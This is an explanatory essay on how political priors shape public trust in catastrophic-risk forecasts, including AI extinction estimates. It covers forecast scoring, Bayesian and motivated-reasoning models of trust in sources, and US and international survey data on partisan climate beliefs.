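# Political ideology and trust in forecasts of catastrophic risk

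## Why the public must choose whom to believe about catastrophe

Catastrophic risks are those that could harm a large share of humanity. Most people know of them only through other people's forecasts, which conflict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity up to 2100. The median specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding record on short-range questions, put it at about 0.38%. The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's forecasts much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

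A voter who hears one estimate of a 3% chance of extinction and another of 0.38% cannot check either. The event is decades away, and the arguments depend on computer science and geopolitics that take years to learn. The difference matters because, with about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance amounts to some 240 million expected deaths and a 0.38% chance to some 30 million.

Members of the public can't safely rely on their own estimates either. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower, according to the discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The example probabilities that respondents saw may also have affected their answers. But estimates that change this much with how the question is presented don't reflect a firm opinion.

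Members of the public have to decide whom to believe about catastrophic risks, and their politics may influence the decision. A political prior is what a person already believes about a risk, or about those who warn of it, because of party, ideology or cultural values. Researchers try to establish how much such priors affect trust in forecasts, and whether relying on them is a mistake.

### What a forecast commits its author to

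A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, usually with a deadline, and people can later check whether the event happened. The number matters because forecasts in ordinary language are hard to prove wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and that forecasters who appear to have been wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually.

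The wording of the event matters just as much. The 2022 tournament had separate questions on extinction and on "catastrophe", which meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction because it also covers a comparably permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. When the threshold is much lower, superforecasters can even give a higher probability than experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked for the probability of an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62%, and the public 35%.

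Forecasts can also be conditional. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the 10%-of-humanity scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Two people can agree on both numbers and still give different overall forecasts if they expect different rates of progress.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Researchers measure calibration by grouping a large number of forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened.

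The usual overall measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The average of those squares over all questions is the score, and lower is better. Suppose that two forecasters each answer three questions:

| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
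|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minister resigns | Happened (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A ceasefire holds | Did not (0) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Oil passes a set price | Did not (0) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.13 | | 0.30 |

The bold forecaster was perfect on two of the three questions but still has the worse score. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would also have beaten the bold forecaster, with a score of 0.25.

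A forecaster also gains nothing by misreporting what she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive gives her a worse 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Some researchers add the squared errors for the event happening and not happening, which doubles every score, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

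A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.16, and to lower it she has to tell wet days from dry ones, a skill researchers call resolution.

It takes a long run of questions to distinguish a forecaster's bad judgment from bad luck. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe a 2011 question about whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard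 officer to death. Teams with training in probability averaged 1.44 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), far worse than the 0.5 they would have earned by forecasting 50%. Their forecasts may still have been sensible.

Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it cannbe scored over many cases. Specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If humanity survives to 2100, these forecasts will earn Brier scores of 0.0009 and about 0.00001, a difference too small to show who had the better judgment. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score them. Telling the two figures apart by counting would take something like a hundred comparable worlds, with about three extinctions expected if the specialists are right and fewer than one if the superforecasters are.

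### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2005 he published a study of about 29,000 predictions that 284 specialists had made on subjects such as the stability of states and the risk of war. The specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. The study does not show that experts know nothing, though people often cite it as proof of that. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, the specialists were anonymous and had no competition to win, so the study recorded how they typically performed and left open how well they could do.

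From 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which five research programs competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on geopolitical questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's program, the Good Judgment Project, won. After the first year it put the top 2% of its forecasters into five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. They continued to do well in the second year, though skeptics had predicted that their luck would run out. Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters' forecasts from the first week of a question averaged 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, against roughly 0.4 for members of ordinary teams.

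Some of that margin came from effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later article by the project, concludes that such people are "partly discovered and partly created". As the blog Slate Star Codex observed, the label is only Tetlock's name for the top two percent of forecasters.

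A domain expert is a specialist in the risk in question, with or without a forecasting record. For the 2022 tournament, analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history. Superforecasters have shown accuracy on questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days in the original tournament, but the wait from 2022 to 2100 is about 280 times as long. Domain experts have shown knowledge of the subject, as had Tetlock's specialists. Short-range results don't settle which group a voter should believe. On the first 38 tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no link between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-run dangers.

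Even the people who gather these numbers treat them as tentative. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He argues that the numbers are still worth publishing because lawmakers who debate such risks already rely on some forecast, usually without stating it, and because people who state their numbers can at least see where they disagree.

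### Measuring a person's politics

Studies of trust in forecasts use three measures of political outlook, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

Party is the simplest measure of political ideology. Gallup, the polling company, asks Americans which party they identify with or lean toward. The answers can change quickly. The two parties were level in the first quarter of 2025, and by the fourth the Democrats led by eight points. These shifts can affect the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between supporters of two parties on the same question. The gap can widen because people changed their minds about a risk, or because less committed supporters left a party.

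Ideology is a person's place on a line from left to right. Gallup asks people to describe their own views on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. In 2025, 35% chose one of the conservative labels, 33% chose moderate and 28% chose one of the liberal labels. The Pew Research Center has used a finer scale, from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). Pew's *How liberal or conservative do Democrats and Republicans say they are?* explains that half the respondents saw the scale in reverse order, in case people favored whichever end came first.

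Party and ideology now overlap heavily in the United States, though they are still not interchangeable. Gallup's *U.S. Political Parties Historically Polarized Ideologically* reports that record shares of Republicans called themselves conservative and of Democrats called themselves liberal in 2024. But Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology and their party’s*, a survey of 5,103 adults in April 2026, found that only about a quarter of partisans placed themselves and their party at exactly the same ideological point. Political scientists also dispute whether most voters have an ideology in any demanding sense or have picked up the label that goes with their party.

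Cultural worldview is the least familiar of the measures. It goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people notice the dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues turned the idea into a survey, and they use the term "cultural cognition" for their thesis that people form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Respondents agree or disagree with each statement on a four- or six-point scale, and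 their totals place them on a two-dimensional map.

The map improved on earlier research, which used a separate scale for each worldview, so the same person could come out as both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian. The theory then predicted nothing about which risks that person would take seriously. However, Kahan and colleagues built the new scales with American respondents, and Kahan suspects that a straight translation would work poorly abroad. Several of the scales' statements are also close to policy opinions. If people who call regulation a waste of money also oppose regulating a particular hazard, that finding is partly a result of how the questionnaire was written.

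### Belief, worry, policy and trust

Studies differ as much in what they try to explain as in how they measure politics. Some researchers ask people whether they think a risk is real, or how likely they think it is. Others ask how worried people are, whether they support some law or spending, or how far they trust those giving the warning. Headline writers tend to call all four "concern". Trust here means source credibility, which is how likely a listener thinks it is that a source is informed and truthful.

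A nurse might think there is a one-in-five chance that a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity this century, and trust epidemiologists more than any other profession, yet not be very worried because she got used to the idea years ago. She might also oppose an international treaty on pandemics because she wants her own government to make such decisions. A pollster who asked her only about the treaty would probably conclude, wrongly, that she doubts the danger and distrusts the scientists.

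A low estimate of a risk is weak evidence that someone opposes doing something about it. The superforecasters of 2022 put the probability of extinction from AI at well under 1%, but when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, they gave AI the largest share. These answers are consistent, because their estimate for extinction from nuclear war was even lower, at 0.074%, and money can do more good where little has been spent so far.

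### Three ways politics could enter

The voter's politics might affect whether she believes the 3% or the 0.38% estimate by shaping her beliefs about the risk itself. Even before she knows who produced either figure, the higher one will sound plausible if she thinks that industries usually do harm when governments leave them alone, and the lower one will if she remembers several false alarms about new technology.

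It might also work through her beliefs about the source. She may have no view on AI and still suspect that academics skew their forecasts to support more regulation, or that people who work on AI exaggerate the power of what they build. In either case, she adjusts the specialists' figure downward.

The remaining route is her wish to agree with her group. Her private opinion about extinction in 2100 has almost no effect on whether it happens, but disagreeing with her friends about it could hurt her standing with them. This gives her a reason to weigh the evidence in favor of what they already believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it need not be conscious.

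A poll alone cannot show which of these routes someone took, since any of them could lead liberals and conservatives to trust different forecasters. The routes differ in what would change her mind. If she trusted the specialists less because she thought they had a stake in the answer, proof that they had none should move her back toward 3%. If she did so out of loyalty to her friends, the same proof would have little effect until her friends accepted it too.

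## How reasonable people can come to trust different forecasters

Two people can hear the same warning from the same source, reason about it without error or bias, and still form different opinions of the source, because a warning is evidence about both whether the danger is real and whether the source is competent. A person who already thinks the danger is real gains a reason to trust the source, while a person who finds it far-fetched gains a reason not to.

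### One warning, two listeners

Suppose a science academy is either reliable or unreliable. If it is reliable, it warns of a risk when the risk is real and stays silent when it isn't. If it is unreliable, it warns half the time, regardless of the facts. Two listeners, Maya and Tom, both think there is a 60% chance that the academy is reliable. They disagree about whether climate change will cause a global famine this century, a question that divides their parties. Maya thinks the chance is 80%, and Tom thinks it is 10%. Then the academy warns of the famine.

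Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To apply it, each listener works out how likely each route to this warning was beforehand. A reliable academy would never warn of an unreal risk, so only three routes remain:

| Route to the warning | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable academy, real risk | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Unreliable academy, real risk | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02 |
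| Unreliable academy, unreal risk | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Total chance of a warning | 0.68 | 0.26 |

The risk is real in the first two rows, so each listener's new belief in the famine is the sum of those rows divided by that listener's total. Maya's belief rises to 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94%, and Tom's to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%. The academy is reliable only in the first row, so Maya's trust in it rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 71%, while Tom's falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 23%.

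The warning tripled Tom's estimate of the risk of famine, but he now thinks the academy is probably unreliable. A pollster who asked only about the famine would miss this and conclude that the warning had worked on both listeners, especially Tom. More generally, a warning raises a listener's trust if she already thought the risk more likely than not, because a reliable academy was then more likely to warn than one that warns half the time. If she thought the risk less likely than not, her trust falls, and if she was at exactly 50%, it doesn't change.

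### Distrust that carries over

Now the same academy warns that a solar storm will destroy much of the world's power grid. Neither party has a position on solar storms, and Maya and Tom both put the risk at 10%. They repeat the calculation, starting from their new levels of trust:

| Route to the second warning | Maya (trust 71%) | Tom (trust 23%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable academy, real risk | 0.071 | 0.023 |
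| Unreliable academy, real risk | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| Unreliable academy, unreal risk | 0.132 | 0.346 |
| Total chance of a warning | 0.218 | 0.408 |
| New belief in the risk | 39% | 15% |

If the academy had never mentioned the famine, both would have trusted it at 60% and reached 31%. All of the 24-point gap over solar storms comes from their disagreement about the famine. A researcher who found such a gap in a survey might wrongly look for its cause in something about solar storms that offends one party.

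The second warning also makes both listeners less confident in the first. They thought a solar storm unlikely, so they trust the academy less for having predicted one (32% for Maya, 6% for Tom). Maya's estimate of the famine therefore drops from 94% to 86% and Tom's from 31% to 15%. An organization that warns of many improbable dangers can weaken people's belief in warnings they had accepted.

Maya and Tom would stop disagreeing about the academy's reliability if they learned whether the famine risk was real. If they found out after the first warning that it was, both would put the academy's reliability at 75%, whatever they had believed before. If they found out that it was not, both would put it at zero. But nobody can find out today whether a forecast for 2100 is right, so the gap in trust can last for decades.

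### How much depends on the assumptions

Trust or distrust carries over from one group of forecasters to another only as much as listeners believe the groups' reliability is linked. If Tom thinks the reliability of the academy's climate scientists is unrelated to that of its solar physicists, he can distrust the climate scientists and still reach 31% after hearing the solar physicists' warning. If he and Maya both think there is an even chance that the two groups' reliability is linked, Tom ends at 21% and Maya at 35%.

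Treating reliability as a single trait also mixes up ignorance and bias. The unreliable academy above is ignorant, since it warns at random. An unreliable academy could instead be alarmist and always warn. In that case, the famine warning lowers Tom's trust to 13% and Maya's from 60% to 55%, although she agrees with the academy. An academy suspected of alarmism can gain trust only by sometimes declining to warn.

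The next assumption is that errors are independent, which matters most when several sources agree. If a second academy that Tom trusts at 60% independently reached the same conclusion about the famine, his estimate would rise from 31% to 64%. If it had copied the first, his estimate should stay at 31%. Most real cases are somewhere in between, and listeners may take agreement as a sign of collusion. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning from and about scientists* that 54% of participants lowered their belief in human-caused climate change when a hypothetical scientific consensus rose from 97% to 99%.

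The basic model also assumes that the academy never chooses its words for their effect. Real forecasters may want funding or regulation, and their listeners know it. With strategic speakers, a warning can lower a listener's belief in the risk, which can't happen in the basic model. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that a listener who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests may reasonably do the opposite of what the speaker advises. If Tom thought there was a 60% chance that the academy knew the truth and reported the reverse, and a 40% chance that it was honest, the famine warning would lower his estimate from 10% to about 7%. A backfiring message therefore doesn't by itself prove that the audience is irrational.

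### Using one's own judgment as the yardstick

The example of Maya and Tom doesn't explain why they began with different beliefs about a famine. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how a small bias in people's own reasoning can lead to large differences in trust. In the paper's mathematical model, a person follows a long series of issues, such as how well masks work or how much fraud an election had, and never learns the truth about any of them. She reasons about each issue herself and judges a source by how often it agrees with her. She knows she makes random errors but is sure her reasoning is unbiased.

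Her trust in a source eventually settles at:

trust = source's accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) ÷ her accuracy

Accuracy here means correlation with the truth. Bias means correlation with the conservative position beyond anything the truth would explain, so a liberal bias is negative. Suppose a person has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Her trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 will be 0.6. Her trust in a heavily conservative source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 will be 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2, or 0.65, so she comes to trust it more than the neutral source, which is twice as accurate. Someone with the same accuracy but the opposite bias would have a trust of −0.05 in the conservative source and regard it as worthless.

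Dividing by her own accuracy causes most of the distortion. If her accuracy were 0.5 instead of 0.2, she would rate the conservative source at only 0.44 and prefer the neutral one. People who know that their own judgment is weak expect even an excellent source to agree with them only slightly more often than chance, so they take a little extra agreement as strong evidence of accuracy. This should worry anyone who studies forecasts of extinction, since hardly anyone can judge those well independently.

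Gentzkow and colleagues find that people who see every source can disagree as much as people who see only one, and sometimes more. A biased learner may also become overconfident in her own reasoning, and she comes to believe that her side is closer to the truth on issues in general. An unbiased learner with equally noisy reasoning eventually works out how accurate each source is, so noisy reasoning alone does not cause lasting disagreement about which sources to trust.

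These results describe an idealized learner, and some of them hold only when slanted sources are available. In the basic version of the model, when every source is unbiased, all the learners settle on the most accurate one and their disagreement disappears. The model also isn't a purely rational account of distrust, because Gentzkow and colleagues take the initial slant as given and suggest motivated reasoning as one possible cause.

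### When the same evidence drives people apart

Maya's and Tom's trust in the academy diverged, but both became more worried about famine. Sometimes people who see the same evidence move in opposite directions on the risk itself. When each side strengthens the view it already held, psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have treated it as plainly irrational.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) examines when two people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two people see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones in which white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The paper proves that two people who agree on how evidence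 arises must change their beliefs in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the answer to the question at issue. They can change their beliefs in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing white.

In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that had ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was dangerous. Supporters may have assumed that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant contains them, so the safe ending would have been evidence of safety. Opponents may have assumed that a safe plant doesn't break down, so the breakdown would have been evidence of danger even though it was contained.

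The best-known experiment of this kind, from 1979, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters crime. Each side became surer of its view. To explain this, Jern and colleagues suppose that each reader thinks most experts disagree with her and that researchers sometimes find what they expect to find. She can then attribute the study that contradicts her view to the experts' bias, and see the study that supports it as a result found despite that bias. With their illustrative probabilities, a supporter who starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime rises to about 88%, and an opponent who starts at 20% falls to about 12%.

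Jern and colleagues claim only that such explanations are possible, because nobody asked the participants what they assumed. When the researchers drew the probabilities at random in computer simulations, beliefs diverged in about 5% to 12% of cases, depending on the setup.

Dorst's *Rational Polarization* identifies a more serious limit of this whole family of models. A standard Bayesian can't predict which way her opinion will move on average, because if she could, she should already have moved it. Tom, for example, gave a 26% probability to a famine warning, which would cut his trust in the academy to 23%, and a 74% probability to silence, which would raise it to 73%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the 60% he started with. Yet people often can predict how their politics will develop. A student who moves to a liberal city, for instance, can guess which way her views will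 drift. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if one gives up some of the standard assumptions.

### Wanting a conclusion

The rival account is motivated reasoning, which Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes as Bayes' rule with an extra term. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence × pull of the motive

The last term is 1 for someone with no stake in the answer. Tom began with odds of 1 to 9 on the famine. A warning from an academy he trusts at 60% is four times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, so his odds become 4 to 9, the same 31% he reached earlier. If he badly wants the famine not to happen, and this halves his odds, he ends at 2 to 9, or 18%.

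Tom's sister also starts at 10% and has no wish either way, but she trusts the academy at only 33%. For her the warning is only twice as likely if the risk is real, so she also ends at odds of 2 to 9. A survey of their beliefs before and after the warning couldn't distinguish her from Tom. Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem, and argue that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change suffers from it. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded everyone except Republicans who knew a lot about the subject. Those Republicans may have resisted a conclusion they disliked, or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists to begin with.

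Asking people how much they trust the source may not be enough. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) models people whose wish for one conclusion also distorts their beliefs about related matters, such as the quality and bias of the newspapers that report on it. In this model, low trust can itself result from that wish.

Researchers don't agree on what accurate reasoning would look like. Druckman and McGrath hold that someone who is trying to be accurate judges evidence independently of her existing beliefs about the question, and that rating evidence as weak because it is far from one's own view is a sign of motivated reasoning. Tom is a motivated reasoner by that test, because his trust in the academy fell when he found its warning implausible, even though he only did the arithmetic. It seems better to say that losing trust in this way is consistent with both motivated reasoning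 and an effort to be accurate.

### What experiments can separate

Many experiments find that people favor evidence that supports their own side. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled 51 of them, with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment compared how people judged two versions of information that were as similar as possible except for which side they favored. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, and it was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

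Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that such experiments often can't show that a motive caused the difference. They examine two common designs. In "outcome switching", all participants read about the same research methods, but half see the opposite result. In "party cues", participants read the same information, but the researchers vary who endorses it. Random assignment isolates the effect of a motive only if it changes nothing else relevant, a condition called excludability. Reversing a study's result also changes how plausible the study looks to someone with firm beliefs on the subject. Similarly, if a reader sincerely thinks her party has better judgment, changing the endorser changes the evidence the endorsement gives her. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, accepts that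 the same objection applies to experiments by Kahan and colleagues in which people judged identical protest behavior differently depending on what the protest was about.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich replies that the beliefs people bring to an experiment are themselves the result of motivated reasoning. Williams answers that this may be true, but the experiments can't show it because they provide no evidence about where those beliefs came from. People could have picked them up from misleading sources that they had ordinary reasons to trust.

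Williams nevertheless defends motivated reasoning as an explanation. He argues that, with enough ingenuity, one can invent prior beliefs that make almost any behavior look rational, so the debate shouldn't end just because both theories fit the data. Scientists also prefer theories that are simple and explain many findings at once. He proposes that people who join a party unknowingly start to act like its press secretaries, looking for the best case for their side. That may well be right, but it depends on a judgment about the whole literature rather than any one experiment, and people can reasonably differ on that judgment.

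Other researchers have replied with new experiments. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) ran four studies with 4,010 participants, comparing people who saw the results of politically relevant science when evaluating it with people who did not. Hiding the results is a sensible way to reduce partisan bias, but the comparison alone isn't an adequate test of motive, because people who can't see a result can't use either their wishes or their prior beliefs to judge it.

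Thaler's experiment removes the influence of prior beliefs. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, for example about crime under Barack Obama. Each person gave a number that she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below her number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and she had to judge which. Because she thought both directions were equally likely, the message gave no information about its source, and a Bayesian would not have changed her opinion of the source. But participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, including climate change, and Thaler found it again with new participants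 a year later.

This is good evidence that motives affect trust, and it is hard to explain in any other way. But the messages were artificial, because people don't ordinarily hear that the true answer is higher than their best guess from a source that is either always right or always wrong.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, present realistic information in different orders. Bayes' rule multiplies pieces of evidence together, so a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever the order, but a motivated reader may not. If she learns early that her party supports a measure, she can dismiss the arguments against it as she reads them, whereas if she learns this last, she has already taken them in.

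In their first study, the researchers asked 1,500 Democrats and Republicans about real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show either party's politicians in favor. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favor did, but its effect was no larger when it came first. The participants seem to have treated their party's view as information. However, because politicians within each party disagreed about these measures, the measures may not have stirred much party loyalty. The result could be different for a risk on which people's views had become a sign of party membership.

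Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself. Little and Nunnari's second study does this by randomly assigning people to argue for or against a measure, without mentioning party. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side from the start.

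Neither study can detect whether motives shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began, as Stanovich suspects they did. Little and Nunnari concede that almost no design could, since someone who believes a thing because she wants to will respond to new evidence just like someone who believes it for good reasons. They also suggest, more speculatively, that researchers should worry less about ordinary voters and more about politicians and activists, who spend their time arguing. The same concern may apply to forecasters who have publicly defended the same number for years.

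## Surveys on ideology and belief in climate, pandemic and technology risks

Party support predicts Americans' beliefs about climate change well, nuclear power less well, and genetically modified food hardly at all. Experiments can isolate a motive in a few thousand volunteers, but only surveys can measure how far apart the parties are in the whole population, and on which risks.

### Climate change

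*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (2016), by Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. It expressed the link between each factor and belief in climate change as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other can account for.

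| Trait or opinion | Correlation with belief in climate change |
|---|---|
| Seeing the natural environment as fragile | 0.49 |
| Trust in scientists | 0.37 |
| Thinking that scientists agree | 0.35 |
| Supporting a more left-wing party | 0.30 |
| Free-market ideology | −0.30 |
| Individualistic values | −0.28 |
| Hierarchical values | −0.26 |
| Liberal or left-wing ideology | 0.15 |
| Age | −0.13 |
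| Education | 0.12 |
| Experience of extreme weather | 0.05 |

Party accounts for about 9% of the variation in belief, and its correlation with belief is twice that of education or age. Kahan's two cultural scales predict belief about as well as party does.

Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people's views on climate change follow their party more closely than their ideology. The comparison is weakened by a difference in countries, since the party data come from American and Australian polls, while the ideology data come from American polls and a survey of 32 countries. If politics matters less to climate opinion in most of those 32 countries, that alone would make the measured link with ideology weaker. The data also stop in 2014.

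In the United States, the gap is now much larger than in the pooled figures. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that rising temperatures were due more to human pollution than to natural changes. By March 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, so the partisan gap had grown from 20 points to 62.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults in the same month, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity, a gap of 54 points (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Treating party and belief as yes-or-no variables gives a correlation of about 0.54, which would account for 29% of the variation.

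Gallup and Pew differ more in their national figures than in the political gap they find. Gallup found that 64% of Americans attribute warming to human activity, and Pew found 48%. Gallup asks people to choose between human and natural causes, whereas Pew also lets them answer that they aren't sure or that there is no solid evidence of warming, and 29% of its respondents chose one of those answers. Many people who choose a side in a two-way question may have no settled view.

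Views on climate change vary within both parties. Kennedy and Pula report that 14% of conservative Republicans blame human activity for it, compared with 31% of moderate and liberal Republicans. The figure is 39% among Republicans under 30 and 8% among those 65 and older. Democrats show no such difference by age.

The parties also differ on worry, trust and policy, though by different amounts. Only 6% of Republicans worry "a great deal" about global warming, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded, while the share among Democrats has averaged 69% since 2017. Most Republicans (71%) think the news exaggerates the problem, and most Democrats (65%) think it understates it. Only a fifth of Republicans attribute climate change mainly to people, but 54% told Pew that the United States should take part in international efforts on climate change, as did 92% of Democrats.

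Hornsey and colleagues also found that belief in climate change was only loosely related to support for climate policy. Belief had a correlation of 0.38 with a general willingness to put the environment ahead of the economy, 0.32 with support for specific policies, and 0.21 with support for a tax or other price on carbon. Belief predicted support less well when a policy would cost the respondent more.

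Democrats and Republicans who experience the same weather evidently interpret it differently. In a Pew survey, 85% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said extreme weather had become more frequent, and Democrats were far more likely to say so in all four regions of the United States.

### Other countries

A survey of 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories found a correlation of 0.44 in the United States between placing oneself on the political right and being skeptical about human-caused climate change. The correlation was 0.30 in Australia, 0.16 in Canada, 0.08 in Britain, about zero in France and Germany, and −0.20 in India, where people on the right were somewhat less skeptical. Each sample had only about 200 people, so any single figure could easily be off by 0.15, but the American correlation was still significantly larger than every other country's except Australia's.

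The researchers also tested whether skepticism was linked to position on a liberal-to-conservative scale, individualistic values, hierarchical values and belief in conspiracy theories. The United States was the only country where all five measures predicted skepticism. Roughly three-quarters of the comparisons showed no significant link.

These results suggest that conservatism does not in itself make people reject climate science, because if it did, it should do so in Germany as well. The researchers suspect that American politicians, industries and think tanks taught conservatives to see the subject as political. They also found that conservatism predicted skepticism more strongly in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. That would make sense if people become more skeptical when the proposed remedy threatens industries they depend on.

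### Science literacy and education

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan and colleagues tested the common explanation that climate skeptics don't know enough science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and gave them tests of basic scientific facts and numerical problems. People who scored higher on the tests were, on average, slightly less concerned about climate change.

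That average combined opposite trends in two groups. Concern rose slightly with test scores among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, but fell among people with hierarchical and individualistic values. The two groups therefore disagreed most when their members were good at science and arithmetic.

Kahan interprets this as motivated reasoning, with people who reason well being better at defending what their group believes. But people who know more science probably also follow the news more closely and so know better which experts their own side trusts, and this could explain the result instead. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish these explanations.

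Pew's 2026 survey shows a similar split by education, which is a cruder measure than a science test:

| Education | Democrats who blame human activity | Republicans who blame human activity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 63% | 20% | 43 points |
| Some college | 72% | 20% | 52 points |
| College degree | 86% | 22% | 64 points |
| Postgraduate degree | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

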